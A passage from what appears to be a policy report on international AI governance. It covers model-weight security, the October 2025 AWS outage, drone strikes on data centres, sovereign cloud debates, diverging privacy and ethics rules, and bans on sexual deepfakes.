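Cloud providers and developers share responsibility for security. The provider guards the building, keeps the hardware up to date and controls the network. The developer decides which employees can reach the model's weights and has to protect its own software. Heim and colleagues emphasise that a locked data centre doesn't help if an engineer gives away a password. They judged that a careful provider and developer could together stop most opportunistic attackers, but that their defences were "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers.

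Laws mostly set goals without specifying how strong the defences must be. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, but lets them choose the level of protection. The Atlantic Council notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to build security into digital products, will be enforced from 2027.

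The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced the framework and formally withdrew it in November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips. An export control of this kind governs where a developer may send its weights, so it can't replace a standard for protecting them from theft.

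The Atlantic Council also finds large gaps in how companies handle flaws in cloud systems. Providers don't consistently disclose flaws that they can fix without their customers' help, and nobody systematically checks whether a flaw in one cloud also exists in others, even though competitors often use the same software. In July 2025, researchers found a flaw in a widely used Nvidia tool that could let an attacker escape the isolated area where a customer's program runs, whichever provider hosted it. Newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips may have less experienced security teams, and developers who are desperate for chips may not ask many questions about security.

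The risk of a model being stolen depends largely on its least secure copy. Suppose a developer runs the same model in three countries, and the chance of theft is 1% a year in two of them and 10% in the third. The chance of at least one theft is then about 12% a year. Perfect security in the first two countries would reduce it only to 10%, while bringing the third up to their standard would reduce it to about 3%. A country with secure data centres therefore has reason to care about security in other countries that host its developers' models.

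Each government wants its own companies' model weights to be safe, but its intelligence services might like to copy a rival's. Rivals could probably share minimum standards for guarding data centres, since each benefits from following them whatever the other does. Sharing knowledge of security flaws requires more trust, because intelligence services may want to exploit them. The Atlantic Council recommends that the United States and the United Kingdom first align their practices for disclosing cloud flaws and then include the EU. This group is a realistic start, but it leaves out China, whose developers could lose a dangerous model to the same thieves.

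## Keeping cloud services running across borders

The companies that guard model weights also run computers for hospitals, banks and ministries. A fault at one of them can therefore stop services in many countries at once, even without an attack. To limit the damage, governments could agree that providers and their customers should report outages in a common format, test whether they can recover, and avoid relying on a single point of failure. They could also agree that armies should not attack civilian data centres.

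### How a fault in Virginia spread abroad

Cloud providers group their data centres into regions and usually divide each region into zones, so that a fire or power cut stops only part of the region. Zones don't help when the fault is in software that the whole region shares.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had such a fault in its Northern Virginia region on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find the database through DNS, the internet's address book. One AWS program regularly produced plans for which addresses to list, and three identical programs, each in a different zone, applied them.

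AWS ran three copies of the program so that one could fail safely, but that night two of them working at once caused a fault. One copy was unusually slow. A second put a newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones. Just then, the slow copy overwrote the new plan with an outdated one, relying on an earlier check that its plan was the latest. The second copy then deleted the outdated plan, which left the database with no addresses.

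| Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 h | The database's addresses disappear |
| 50 min | Engineers find the cause |
| 2 h 37 min | Engineers restore the addresses |
| 5 h 40 min | Some new servers start again, but many soon lack network connections |
| 10 h 48 min | New servers get their connections at normal speed |
| 14 h 32 min | The main disruption ends |
| About 28 h | Engineers restore the last affected data-analysis systems |

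Most of the delay came after engineers had fixed the original fault. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of them, and there were so many to restore that the new registrations expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks wrongly failed working equipment and took it out of service, until engineers disabled the automatic removal.

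Servers already running in Virginia mostly kept going, but some users couldn't log in to manage their systems in other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers of AWS's data-analysis service in every region couldn't run queries with one common type of login, because a defect made the service look up users in Virginia. A German hospital that kept all its data in Germany could still have been unable to analyse it. Customers also couldn't open support cases, because a faulty subsystem turned legitimate users away after the support site had moved to another region as planned.

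The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. The AI search company Perplexity also went offline, and its chief executive blamed AWS.

Shared software can cause the same problem even when organizations use different cloud providers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and hospitals in several countries postponed treatment. A hospital that had split its work between two clouds could have lost service on both if it ran CrowdStrike's software on Windows machines in each.

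Governments often learn about such dependence only when something breaks. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that most states don't know in detail which critical services rely on which large data centres, or where those data centres are.

### Reporting outages and testing recovery

AWS published its account because it has promised a public summary after any failure with broad and significant effects on customers. The summary covers the scope, causes and remedies, and stays online for at least five years. This voluntary norm is useful, but the summary comes only after the company has closed the incident. Regulators need facts while banks are still offline, and it helps if every company presents them in the same way.

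Finance has the most developed rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of noticing it. Banks must also test their systems and keep a register of their technology contracts.

The registers help supervisors find shared dependence that no single bank can see. Suppose 40 banks each have a backup payments company, and 30 of those companies rent servers in the same region. A supervisor with all 40 registers could spot the overlap. The EU's three financial supervisors started with these registers when deciding which suppliers to oversee directly, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They chose 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to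 TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that each supplier has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. The overseer can inspect a supplier and fine it for refusing to cooperate, but relies mostly on recommendations when it wants a system redesigned.

The United Kingdom has a similar regime. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four providers. Since 13 July 2026 they have had to manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The rules also require regular tests of how a provider would cope with severe disruption.

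According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a parliamentary committee asked the Treasury in January 2026 to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The first four companies designated include none that mainly develops AI models. If a bank's fraud checks depend on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, the regime covers the cloud service the model runs on but not necessarily the model.

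Three of the four companies on the British list are the providers' Irish or Luxembourg subsidiaries, so British regulators are overseeing firms based in the EU. They have signed a memorandum with their EU counterparts on sharing information and coordinating oversight, and neither side had to adopt the other's law.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries and a few others, has tried to standardize incident reports. In April 2025 it published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, or FIRE. FIRE is a common list of items that regulators can build into their own forms, such as when an incident began, which services it affected and what caused it. Computers can read the format, so one authority can pass a report to another without retyping it.

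FIRE is voluntary, and it leaves deadlines to each regulator. Suppose a bank with offices in Frankfurt and New York notices an outage at 9:00 and decides at 11:00 that it is serious enough to report. The European report is due by 15:00. American bank regulators allow 36 hours from the decision, so their report is due at 23:00 the next day. With FIRE, the bank could use one description of the incident for both reports, but it would still have a separate legal duty to file each one. FIRE therefore aligns how firms describe incidents more than what they must do, though shared wording is much of the value of a reporting format.

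The rules on single points of failure are less strict. DORA requires banks to assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier and to plan how they would leave it, but doesn't require them to use two. Running everything on two clouds is expensive and often means giving up features that only one provider offers.

Rules outside finance are less detailed. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud providers to warn national authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, whoever their customers are. *Cloud Reassurance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) proposes a broader approach in which providers, customers, insurers and governments share responsibility for preventing very large cloud failures and coping with the losses. No government appears to have adopted the whole framework. The EU and British regimes apply the related idea that customers can't manage this risk alone, but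 lawmakers had approved the basis for both before Carnegie published its proposal.

### Attacks on data centres

Cloud backup plans mostly assume that outages are accidental. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial cloud data centres. Banking and payment services went offline, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

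The UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace barely cover this. Under one of the 11 norms, states should not use cyber operations that violate international law to damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. Under another, they should protect their own critical infrastructure. Both norms concern hacking, so a drone attack falls under the law of armed conflict instead.

International humanitarian law prohibits attacks on civilian objects, but a data centre can lose its protection if an army uses it. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, it becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the site as civilian.

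Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians, and governments disagree about how to count the harm to civilians. The United States and Israel treat such a building as a single military target, so an attacker needn't weigh the damage to civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh that damage and reduce it where feasible. If an army used 2% of a building's servers and hospitals and shops used the rest, damage to the other 98% wouldn't count in the legal calculation on the American view, but injuries to staff and damage to neighbouring buildings would.

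Iran argued that the US military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to Lawfare. Just Security found no public evidence for or against this. Iranian state media also said the attack was meant to identify the sites' military role. An attack for that purpose would be unlawful, because an attacker has to establish a target's military role before firing.

Lawfare mentions reports that American and Israeli forces responded by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, after which Iranian news agencies listed dozens of facilities in the region as suitable targets. Iran's security chief threatened data centres and undersea cables again in October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

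Russia and Ukraine followed the same pattern. From late September, Russian forces damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies in Ukraine. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026) takes its title from the Russian defence ministry's phrase for the campaign. Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. President Volodymyr Zelensky said "We hit back" after the first strike. Later strikes hit sites belonging to the bank Sber and the social network VKontakte, and experts think repairs could take months or years, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

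Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that users abroad also had trouble with Yandex's apps. Even so, countries at war have little reason to spare each other's data centres, because each hopes to gain from the other's losses. Retaliation might eventually make attacks unattractive to both sides, but in 2026 it mainly led to more attacks.

Governments could do more on their own to protect civilians by keeping military work out of commercial data centres. UNIDIR asks whether the duty to take feasible precautions might require physical separation. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that where a country puts its data centres in peacetime may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. The United States already requires cloud contractors to keep its military data inside the country or on defence department premises unless an official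 makes an exception. But an enemy might not believe a government's promise to keep military work separate, and RUSI notes that attackers can't reliably tell what a large commercial data centre is being used for.

Recovery rules are more dependable because they work whether or not the enemy shows restraint. In September, AWS told customers it couldn't recover data stored only at two of the sites Iran had damaged, although most customers had been able to resume work in other regions. According to Slashdot's *Ukraine Strikes Cause Permanent Data Loss at Russia's Yandex Cloud* (2026), Yandex permanently lost 2.84% of customer data, but customers who had switched on its backup tools lost nothing. Yandex now backs up new virtual machines automatically by default.

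### Should a country own its cloud?

Moving work abroad in an emergency is possible only if the law allows it. Sovereign-cloud rules make this harder by requiring some combination of local storage, local staff and local ownership. France's SecNumCloud label, for example, limits non-European shareholders to 24% of a provider individually and 39% together.

Supporters of local storage rules fear surveillance and being cut off from cloud services. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court can order an American company to hand over data it stores in Europe. In June 2025, a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate that he couldn't guarantee this would never happen to French data. Local storage doesn't prevent it, because the order applies to the company wherever its servers are, so some governments also want rules on who owns cloud providers.

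The fear of being cut off is also reasonable. Microsoft suspended services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025 after the EU imposed sanctions on it, and restored them after the refiner went to court. According to Just Security, Microsoft also stopped an Israeli military intelligence unit from using some of its cloud, which the unit had reportedly used to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. People may support one decision and oppose the other, but in both cases a foreign company could switch off a service its customer relied on. The US government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave other governments another example.

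The main argument against sovereign clouds is that they can rule out the best form of backup, a second site in another country. Suppose each data centre has a 1% chance a year of a long outage that affects only that site, and each country has a 0.5% chance a year of a war or blackout that stops all its data centres. The chance that two sites both fail in a given year is then about 0.51% if they are in the same country and about 0.02% if they are in different countries. The second figure assumes that wars and blackouts in the two countries are unrelated and that the sites don't share faulty software.

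Ukrainian law kept important government data inside the country until February 2022, when parliament changed the rules days before the Russian invasion and officials began copying data to clouds abroad. Russia had spent years bringing its digital services under national control. nra.lv's *Ukrainas uzbrukumi Krievijas datu centriem bijuši agresoram ļoti sāpīgi* (2026), a Latvian news report, concludes that Ukraine's October strikes on Russian data centres exposed the weaknesses of Russia's "sovereign internet" and centralised data.

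Sovereign clouds can also cost more, because a small national provider can't spread its spending on security and spare capacity over as many customers. But foreign ownership can add risk in wartime. RUSI points out that Iran seems to have chosen the Gulf sites partly because an American company ran them, so hiring a well-known foreign provider may attract an attack that a local provider would not.

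One compromise is Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which holds copies of its most important state databases. The data stays under Estonian control, with legal protection similar to a diplomatic mission's. This took an agreement between only two governments that trust each other, and similar arrangements for every bank and hospital would be much harder to make.

### Why the EU agreed on reports but not on ownership

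EU governments have argued for years over whether a cloud provider's ownership should affect its security certification. In 2019 the European Commission asked the EU's cybersecurity agency to prepare a certification scheme for cloud services. Some drafts would have reserved the highest level for providers with headquarters in the EU and protection from foreign law. France, Italy and Spain supported this, but the Netherlands, Ireland and several others objected that it would shut out American providers and raise costs. A 2024 draft dropped the ownership conditions, but France and some European providers objected, and the scheme was still not in force at the start of 2026. In January the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would deal with risky foreign suppliers separately from technical certification, which would move the ownership dispute to a different law without settling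 it.

The same governments had agreed on DORA, which sets the same rules in all their countries for reporting a bank's outage. DORA and the ownership rules cover many of the same companies, and supporters defend both as security measures. But no company loses a contract because outage reports are standardized. An ownership rule decides which companies can compete and whose courts can demand the data, so a French provider may gain from a rule that a Dutch bank has to pay for. DORA creates a smaller version of this conflict by letting banks keep using a critical provider from outside the EU only if the provider sets up a subsidiary inside it. American companies can meet that condition fairly easily because it doesn't require them to sell their European business.

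Agreement on reporting has limits too. A register showing which data centre runs a country's payments helps regulators, but it could also help attackers choose targets, a risk that has been obvious since March 2026. The UK and the EU can exchange such details. Rival governments can adopt the same form for reporting outages, but they are unlikely to share the completed reports with each other.

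## Why privacy and ethics rules have converged less

Governments disagree about privacy for many of the same reasons they disagree about who should own a country's cloud, which is partly an argument about who can read the data stored there. In 2019 organisations around the world were publishing very similar principles for AI, so few people would have predicted that ethics and privacy would be hard to agree on.

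### Principles that everyone could sign

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations, 88% of them published after 2016. They identified 11 principles and counted how many documents mentioned each. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. They counted safety and security under avoiding harm, so more documents mentioned fairness than safety.

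These numbers overstate how much the documents agreed. No principle appeared in all 84. Documents that called for transparency differed on what developers should disclose, from source code and data use to their systems' limitations and their investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. The sample was also narrow, with 34 documents from the United States and the United Kingdom and none from China or any individual country in Africa or South America.

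Governments soon signed similar principles. The OECD adopted its set in 2019, and the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, committed to principles drawn from it. UNESCO's recommendation followed in 2021. But Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted it had since worked with UNESCO to put it into practice.

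Governments that share a principle can still regulate facial recognition differently. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI. Roberts and colleagues observe that the EU's version of fairness involved banning the technology, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability. The EU's final AI Act is less strict, letting police use live facial recognition in some cases, but it bans systems that infer people's race from their faces or other biometric data.

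### Where binding rules part

Governments disagree much more openly once they have to tell companies what to do. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models' answers. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. In another order in December 2025, he criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it might force models to give false answers.

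China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The same article also requires them to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health, so Chinese and European rules overlap in places.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring and, with a few exceptions, software that reads emotions at work or school. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for loans, to check their training data for bias and make sure a human can oversee the system. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

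Suppose a company's recruitment software recommends 30% of male applicants for an interview but only 20% of female applicants. Under the high-risk rules, a European regulator could ask what the developer did to find and correct any bias. The current US administration would worry more that the developer might alter accurate scores to close the gap. Both could accept the same figures and still disagree about what the developer should do.

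Governments can tolerate this disagreement more easily than one about biological weapons. A developer can sell one version of its software in Berlin and another in Boston, and the Boston version does little harm in Berlin. The developer has to pay for the extra version, but the cost is fairly small, and no government faces a catastrophe if the talks fail. Models with downloadable weights are a partial exception, because a Chinese model that avoids certain political subjects can still avoid them when people run it in other countries.

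The Council of Europe's AI convention was supposed to turn shared values into binding law. Countries are still signing it, and Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, a Dutch government log, records five new signatories between September 2025 and June 2026, including Uruguay and Albania. Ratification is much slower. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), 20 months after it opened for signature.

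The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs but not towards the three that must come from members. The Dutch Treaty Database doesn't list any of the EU's 27 countries as a separate signatory, so the three will probably have to come from countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine. The treaty also can't take effect until at least three months after the fifth ratification, as *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains. Even if four more countries ratified it before the end of December 2026, it wouldn't take effect until April 2027.

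When the convention opened for signature, critics said it had loopholes and no means of enforcement, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. Council of Europe conventions have generally taken a long time to ratify, so this one's delay isn't strong evidence that ethics is unusually hard to agree on. Governments also have no general AI safety treaty to compare it with.

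### One hospital under four privacy laws

Suppose a hospital wants to sell a foreign company access to the scans and medical records of 50,000 patients so the company can train a model to detect cancer. The hospital replaces the patients' names with codes and keeps the list that matches each code to a name.

If the hospital is in the EU, the records still count as personal data for the hospital, because it can work out whose they are. It needs a legal ground for using health data, such as the patients' explicit consent, and a permitted way of sending the data abroad. The European Commission has recognised Japan's privacy protection as adequate, so sending the records to a Japanese company needs no special approval. To send them to a Chinese company, the hospital would normally have to use a standard contract and check whether Chinese law undermines that contract. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator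 fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company hadn't shown that European users' data was well enough protected when staff in China accessed it.

An American hospital has to follow HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, which mostly regulates who receives records and hardly addresses which country they go to. The Justice Department's 2025 rule on sensitive data applies only if the buyer has ties to China or another "country of concern". It covers health data on more than 10,000 Americans, according to the National Law Review, so it would generally forbid the hospital from selling that many patients' records to a Chinese company. Anonymising or encrypting the records wouldn't exempt the sale (ReadRegs, *Title 28*).

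The American rule can apply to a finished model. The law firm Jackson Lewis quotes an official example in which a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. If the chatbot can reproduce the records, and the subsidiary knows or should know this, selling the subscription counts as selling the data.

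The DOJ's sensitive data rule is meant to protect national security, so it works differently from a privacy law. Occidental College's guide for researchers, *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, compares it to an export control. SecurityWeek reports that the government worries rivals could use the data to improve AI that helps them choose people to blackmail or spy on.

A Chinese hospital would need the government to assess the transfer first, because it involves sensitive data on at least 10,000 people. Under rules that the Chinese regulator relaxed in 2024, a hospital sending fewer records can usually sign a standard contract and file it with the authorities. An Indian hospital would have the most freedom. India's 2023 privacy law, which the government is introducing in stages, allows transfers to any country the government hasn't restricted, but the hospital remains responsible for protecting the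 data.

*The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) scores countries' general privacy laws from 0 (no limits on sending data abroad) to 6 (approval required for every transfer). The table adds these scores to the hospital example.

| Hospital's location | Score | What mainly decides whether it can send the records | Does full anonymisation help? |
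|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | Whether the buyer has ties to a country of concern | Not if the buyer has such ties |
| India | 1 | Whether the government has restricted the destination | Yes |
| EU | 4 | How well the data will be protected abroad | Yes |
| China | 6 | The government's assessment | Yes, unless the state considers the data important for other reasons |

The United States scores 0 because it has no general federal privacy law, even though its rule for Chinese buyers is stricter than any EU rule. The American and Chinese rules happen to use almost the same threshold of 10,000 patients, but this isn't convergence that helps the hospital when each government uses the threshold to decide what its rival may have.

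Better technology won't remove the disagreement either. A perfect method of anonymising records would satisfy the EU, which wants to protect the patient, but not the United States, which wants to keep the data from a rival. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) points out that "privacy" has no universally accepted definition.

### What divergence costs, and who gains from it

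Patients with rare diseases may lose the most from these barriers. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a hospital with 50,000 patients has about five cases. One hospital of that size in each of the four places would give a total of about 20, but a developer that can't combine their records may have to train its model on five. It could instead send the model to each hospital in turn, which keeps the records where they are but takes more work and doesn't satisfy every legal objection.

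Companies also pay more for computing. Kässi and Lehdonvirta model a strict transfer law as a quota that makes companies do a certain share of their computing at home. Suppose an hour of computing costs $1.00 abroad and $1.50 at home. A law that keeps 40% of the work at home raises the average price to $1.20. A company that used to buy 1,000 hours abroad might now buy 850, but 340 of those would be new business for domestic data centres.

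To see whether this happens in practice, the two economists examined data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. In that time, 71 countries had or adopted transfer laws at least as strict as the EU's. They compared countries that tightened their laws with those that had not yet done so or never did.

Across all countries, stricter laws preceded about 0.7 extra data centre openings per country a year, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The result was clearer in countries whose industries sell mainly to consumers and therefore probably handle more personal data. These countries gained about 1.3 data centres a year, a third more than before. Larger economies gained about one a year, though the evidence for this is weaker, and smaller economies had no measurable gain.

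The privacy laws probably caused at least part of the increase. If governments had simply been encouraging data centres in general, cryptocurrency data centres, which don't process personal data, should have shown a similar rise, but they didn't. The finding isn't conclusive, though. The result for consumer economies held up when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, but it was no longer statistically significant when they corrected for having tested several groups of countries. Governments may also have introduced other digital policies at the same time.

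If the finding is right, strict transfer laws bring data-centre owners more customers and may give the government more tax revenue and less dependence on foreign infrastructure, but hospitals, banks and shops pay more for computing. Small countries may face these higher prices while getting very little of the investment in data centres.

This reduces the motive to converge. Suppose a common transfer rule would save a country's companies 5 but cost its data-centre industry 3, and the government values keeping data at home at another 3. The government would lose 1 overall by agreeing, so it would refuse, although most of the country's companies would be better off. If it valued keeping data at home at only 1, it would gain 1 by agreeing, but data-centre owners might still lobby hard against the rule, because they would each lose a lot while the savings were spread across thousands of companies.

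Neighbouring governments may not object much either. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no sign that a country with a new transfer law took data centres from others in its region, although their test couldn't detect losses outside the region. A government has less reason to seek a common rule with its neighbour if the neighbour's law isn't drawing investment away.

Weak privacy rules have defenders too. Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* reports that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that some privacy requirements for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Businesses in one country may therefore want to keep a strict privacy law while those in another oppose adopting one.

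Governments may sincerely want to protect patients or keep out spies, and none of this proves that they tighten privacy laws to attract data centres. But once a law has brought investment, a government has more to lose by giving it up. A country gains nothing similar from a stolen model that terrorists could use, although lax safety rules might also attract some business.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

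The most direct comparison of U.S. and Chinese views only partly supports the idea that safety is easier to agree on. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. Most were government policies and regulations or company papers, and the Chinese set included two proposals for an AI law. The researchers left out international declarations to focus on what each side tells people at home.

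They read the documents line by line in the original languages and picked out 430 relevant quotations, labelling each with the risk or policy it discussed. Two researchers then separately graded how far the two countries agreed on each topic, and discussed any differences until they reached the same grade. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some overlap but also important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

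| Risk | Overlap | What the documents had in common or disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| Limited transparency for users | Strong | Both want users to know more about the systems they use |
| Poor reliability | Strong | Both want systems to work as required |
| Lack of robustness | Moderate | The ideas are similar, but the definitions may differ |
| Bias and discrimination | Moderate | Both mention ethnicity, sex and belief, but bias depends on local context |
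| Lack of explainability | Moderate | American documents are more optimistic about solutions |
| Dangerous capabilities | Moderate | There is more agreement on chemical and biological weapons than on persuasion or loss of control |
| Weak cybersecurity | Moderate | Both want to prevent the theft of model weights |
| Privacy | Weak | American documents pay more attention to privacy-protecting technology |

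Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap. But dangerous capabilities had less overlap than transparency, which is closer to ethics than to safety, and the same amount as bias. Documents that agreed on a topic could also approach it differently. American documents focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, while a Chinese state-linked testing body listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft removed the reference.

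Countries agreed more on their concerns than on how to address them. Overlap was strong only for using AI to improve safety and bringing different groups together to discuss policy. It was moderate for model evaluations, watermarks and outside audits, and weak for liability, risk assessments and rules on disclosing information. The strong agreement on transparency for users therefore didn't extend to disclosure rules.

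The privacy result needs some caution because Siddiqui and colleagues left out China's main privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. This is a serious gap, but including the law might have made the difference look even larger, since the United States has no federal equivalent.

American policy has also changed a great deal. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden's order directed agencies to fight algorithmic discrimination, while Trump has warned in his orders that such efforts can distort AI. The overlap on bias has therefore probably shrunk. Overlap on dangerous capabilities has probably grown, because China's national framework now says more about catastrophic risks and the two governments have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. If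 researchers repeated the study now, they would probably find more overlap on safety, relative to ethics, than in 2024.

### Why bans on sexual deepfakes spread quickly

Rules about dignity can spread quickly, as those against sexual deepfakes have. "Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, usually of women and girls who never agreed to it. South Korea made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes in 2024. In May 2025, the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which criminalizes publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The British government announced plans to ban nudification tools in December 2025. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make such images. An EU ban on nudification apps and AI-made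 child abuse imagery began to apply on 2 December 2026.

Governments already agreed that child abuse imagery was wrong, so they mostly had to extend an existing norm to AI. More than 170 countries have joined a UN protocol from 2000 that requires them to ban child pornography. The protocol defines it as a representation "by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated sexual activity, which is broad enough to cover many AI-made pictures.

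Governments have moved quickly to ban sexual deepfakes because hardly any government wants to defend them and no important industry depends on them. Lawmakers can also describe the forbidden act quite precisely, without agreeing on what dignity means in general. The harm crosses borders easily, but that can't be the main reason for the speed of these bans, because political lies and religious insults cross borders just as easily and governments are nowhere near a common rule on them.

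Governments have converged more on the wrong they want to stop than on whom to punish for it, so the duties still differ. Suppose someone in Seoul uses an app from another country to make a fake nude picture of a colleague, and a friend watches it without sharing it. Korean law can punish both of them. The American law mainly covers publishing the picture and getting it removed, while the EU ban targets the companies that supply or deploy the app.

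### Privacy laws modelled on Europe's

Privacy law is an even bigger exception. Kässi and Lehdonvirta cite a count of 172 countries and autonomous regions that had restricted or complicated transfers of personal data abroad by 2024. Many countries have borrowed from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Privacy rules have spread far more widely than any AI safety law.

Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, so privacy rules have had much longer to spread. The EU also gives other governments a commercial reason to adopt rules like its own, whatever they think about privacy. If the European Commission decides that a country protects personal data well enough, companies can send data there from the EU without extra safeguards, which helps that country's call centres and software companies win European customers.

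But similar laws don't automatically let data move between countries. Under a strict law, each country has to decide whether every other country protects data well enough. The 71 countries with laws at least as strict as the EU's make up 45 jurisdictions if the EU counts as one, and they would need 1,980 separate decisions to recognise one another fully. The EU has recognised fewer than 20 countries and territories. Companies can use contracts in the meantime, but they have to pay lawyers to write them and check that they work.

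The laws are also more alike in what they require of companies than in how they limit the state. India's law, for example, lets the government exempt its own agencies from it. People in Delhi and Paris may have similar rights to correct a shop's records, but their protection from the police is much less similar. Governments have fewer reasons to agree on limits to their own surveillance, because each would have to give up some power and couldn't easily check whether the others had done the same.

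### The case for a global ethics settlement

According to Gabbott, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues in Britain and China think the obstacles to a worldwide agreement on AI ethics are smaller than they look. They argue that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust than real disagreement does. For example, an English translation of China's 2017 AI plan gave the country's goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, which many Americans read as a plan for domination. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, said the aim was to become one global centre among others.

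Western readers may also underestimate how much privacy matters in China. Gabbott mentions reports that the Chinese government banned more than 100 apps in 2019 for violating users' privacy. An industry body with close ties to the state calls on companies to collect personal data only when doing so is lawful and necessary. China and the West may therefore disagree more about the state's access to personal data than about how companies handle it.

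The best argument for a settlement is that governments can accept the same rule for different reasons, as with content labels. A European official might oppose discrimination because every individual has equal rights, while a Chinese official might oppose it because it damages social harmony. Both could agree that a bank's software shouldn't refuse people loans because of their ethnicity. If they waited to agree on the reasons, they might never protect anyone. Scientists can start such discussions when politicians can't, as American and Soviet researchers did at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War.

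People in poorer countries also have a strong claim to a global agreement. They often label data for low pay and have little influence over the companies that use it. A purely national approach would leave many of them dependent on governments that lack the money or will to protect them.

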